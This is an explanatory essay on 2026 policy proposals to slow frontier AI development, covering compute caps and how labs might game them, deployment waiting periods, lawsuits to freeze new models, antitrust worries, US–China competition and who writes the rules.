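In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that limits on computing seem fairly easy to game. A lab might label capability research as safety work, or have another company do it. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) agree that their basic verification method isn't robust enough when labs have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a lab that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, still far below 64 percent.

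Reforms could restrict a lab's work when it is unclear whether that work speeds up AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is much better to restrict some harmless work than to miss work that speeds up AI. But this approach could discourage useful safety research.

Another remedy changes the incentive to cheat. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that labs devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A lab that secretly used this share to make its models more capable would fund all the work itself and then give its discoveries to competitors. Publication would remove the reward for being first without requiring a regulator to decide what counts as safety. But it might discourage labs from testing safety methods on their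 best systems, for fear of revealing how those systems work.

A waiting period would delay labs' use of new models to build their successors. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic waits 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If a lab finished a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers about one model behind. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on computing for AI R&D to a wait, but would ideally combine the two because a cap slows progress immediately and a wait has longer-term benefits.

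### Asking a court to stop the race

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity. The nonprofits argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable.

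The nonprofits' lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits allege that the unlawful practices include developing AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves. The report appeared the day after they sued, when no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

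The suit seeks to impose a common rule without waiting for Congress. An order against all five companies would address each one's argument that it can't stop alone. It would bind Musk and Altman equally, whatever their motives, but it wouldn't bind a new competitor or a lab abroad. Even an unsuccessful case could change incentives a little by making investors and insurers worry about the next one. But it could also make leaders less willing to admit that AI is dangerous, if their warnings become evidence against them.

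### Competition law and concentrated power

Labs could also get into legal trouble by slowing down together. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In the same two-month period, the four companies also faced a lawsuit over their failure to stop.

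AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

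Suspicion of agreements between rival labs is reasonable, because rivals who agree to spend less on research can harm customers as well as reduce danger. But this objection applies to private agreements, not to a speed limit set by law. If Congress or a regulator sets the limit and every lab obeys it, the labs don't need to agree on anything among themselves.

A cap could still help the companies that are already ahead. Fifteen percent of a giant's computing is far more than 15 percent of a start-up's, and a slower race gives a challenger fewer chances to overtake. But the cap would also push computing towards customers, and Westover and Sheffield point out that outside access to models spreads both power and information about what AI can do. Power would probably be more concentrated if one lab won the race outright and kept its best models for its own use.

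### Rivals abroad

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and some estimates suggest the United States could delay for only about a year before losing its lead. The AI Futures Project put that lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped altogether, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models and methods.

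In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the US lead in computing more important. The United States has about nine times as much computing as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If a cap limited research to 15 percent of the American lab's computing, the lab could still do research with an amount equal to 53 percent of the Chinese lab's total. That would roughly match a Chinese lab that devoted half of its computing to research.

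The comparison suggests that the United States could accept a temporary cap, but that holds only if export controls keep working and China doesn't pool its computers in one project. A slower pace would also give American labs time to improve their security. If security doesn't improve, China could steal a new model soon after an American lab builds it, and racing ahead would gain the United States little.

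None of this makes a permanent American slowdown possible if China keeps going. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, says that the technical tools for verifying such an agreement aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

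### Who writes the rules

The people a rule would restrain are also helping to write it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei shouldn't set the pace, even if his concern is genuine, because his company is winning the race. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

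Labs are offering governments detailed plans as well as warnings. One developer's blueprint, released the week Altman met congressional leaders, would turn several state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, wants state rules to remain unless Congress passes something at least as strict, Quartz reported. Such disagreements make it harder for the industry as a group to capture regulators, though any one lab might still get its way.

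The design of a rule can limit the labs' influence. If regulators set a maximum level of risk, each lab will try to persuade the assessors that its models are safe, and the AI Futures Project doubts that many institutions could withstand the pressure. A cap on computing power would require less judgment. It would also be harder for a government to use against a company it disliked, a concern after the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. But a cap restrains careful and careless labs equally, even when a careful one could safely go faster.

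Ambitious leaders will still prefer the rules that suit them. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its computing from research to serving models, and Leicht says cynics might see this as convenient for a company that is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. But a lab that backs a cap because it is behind would help slow the leaders just as much as one that backs it out of fear, as long as the auditors check both.
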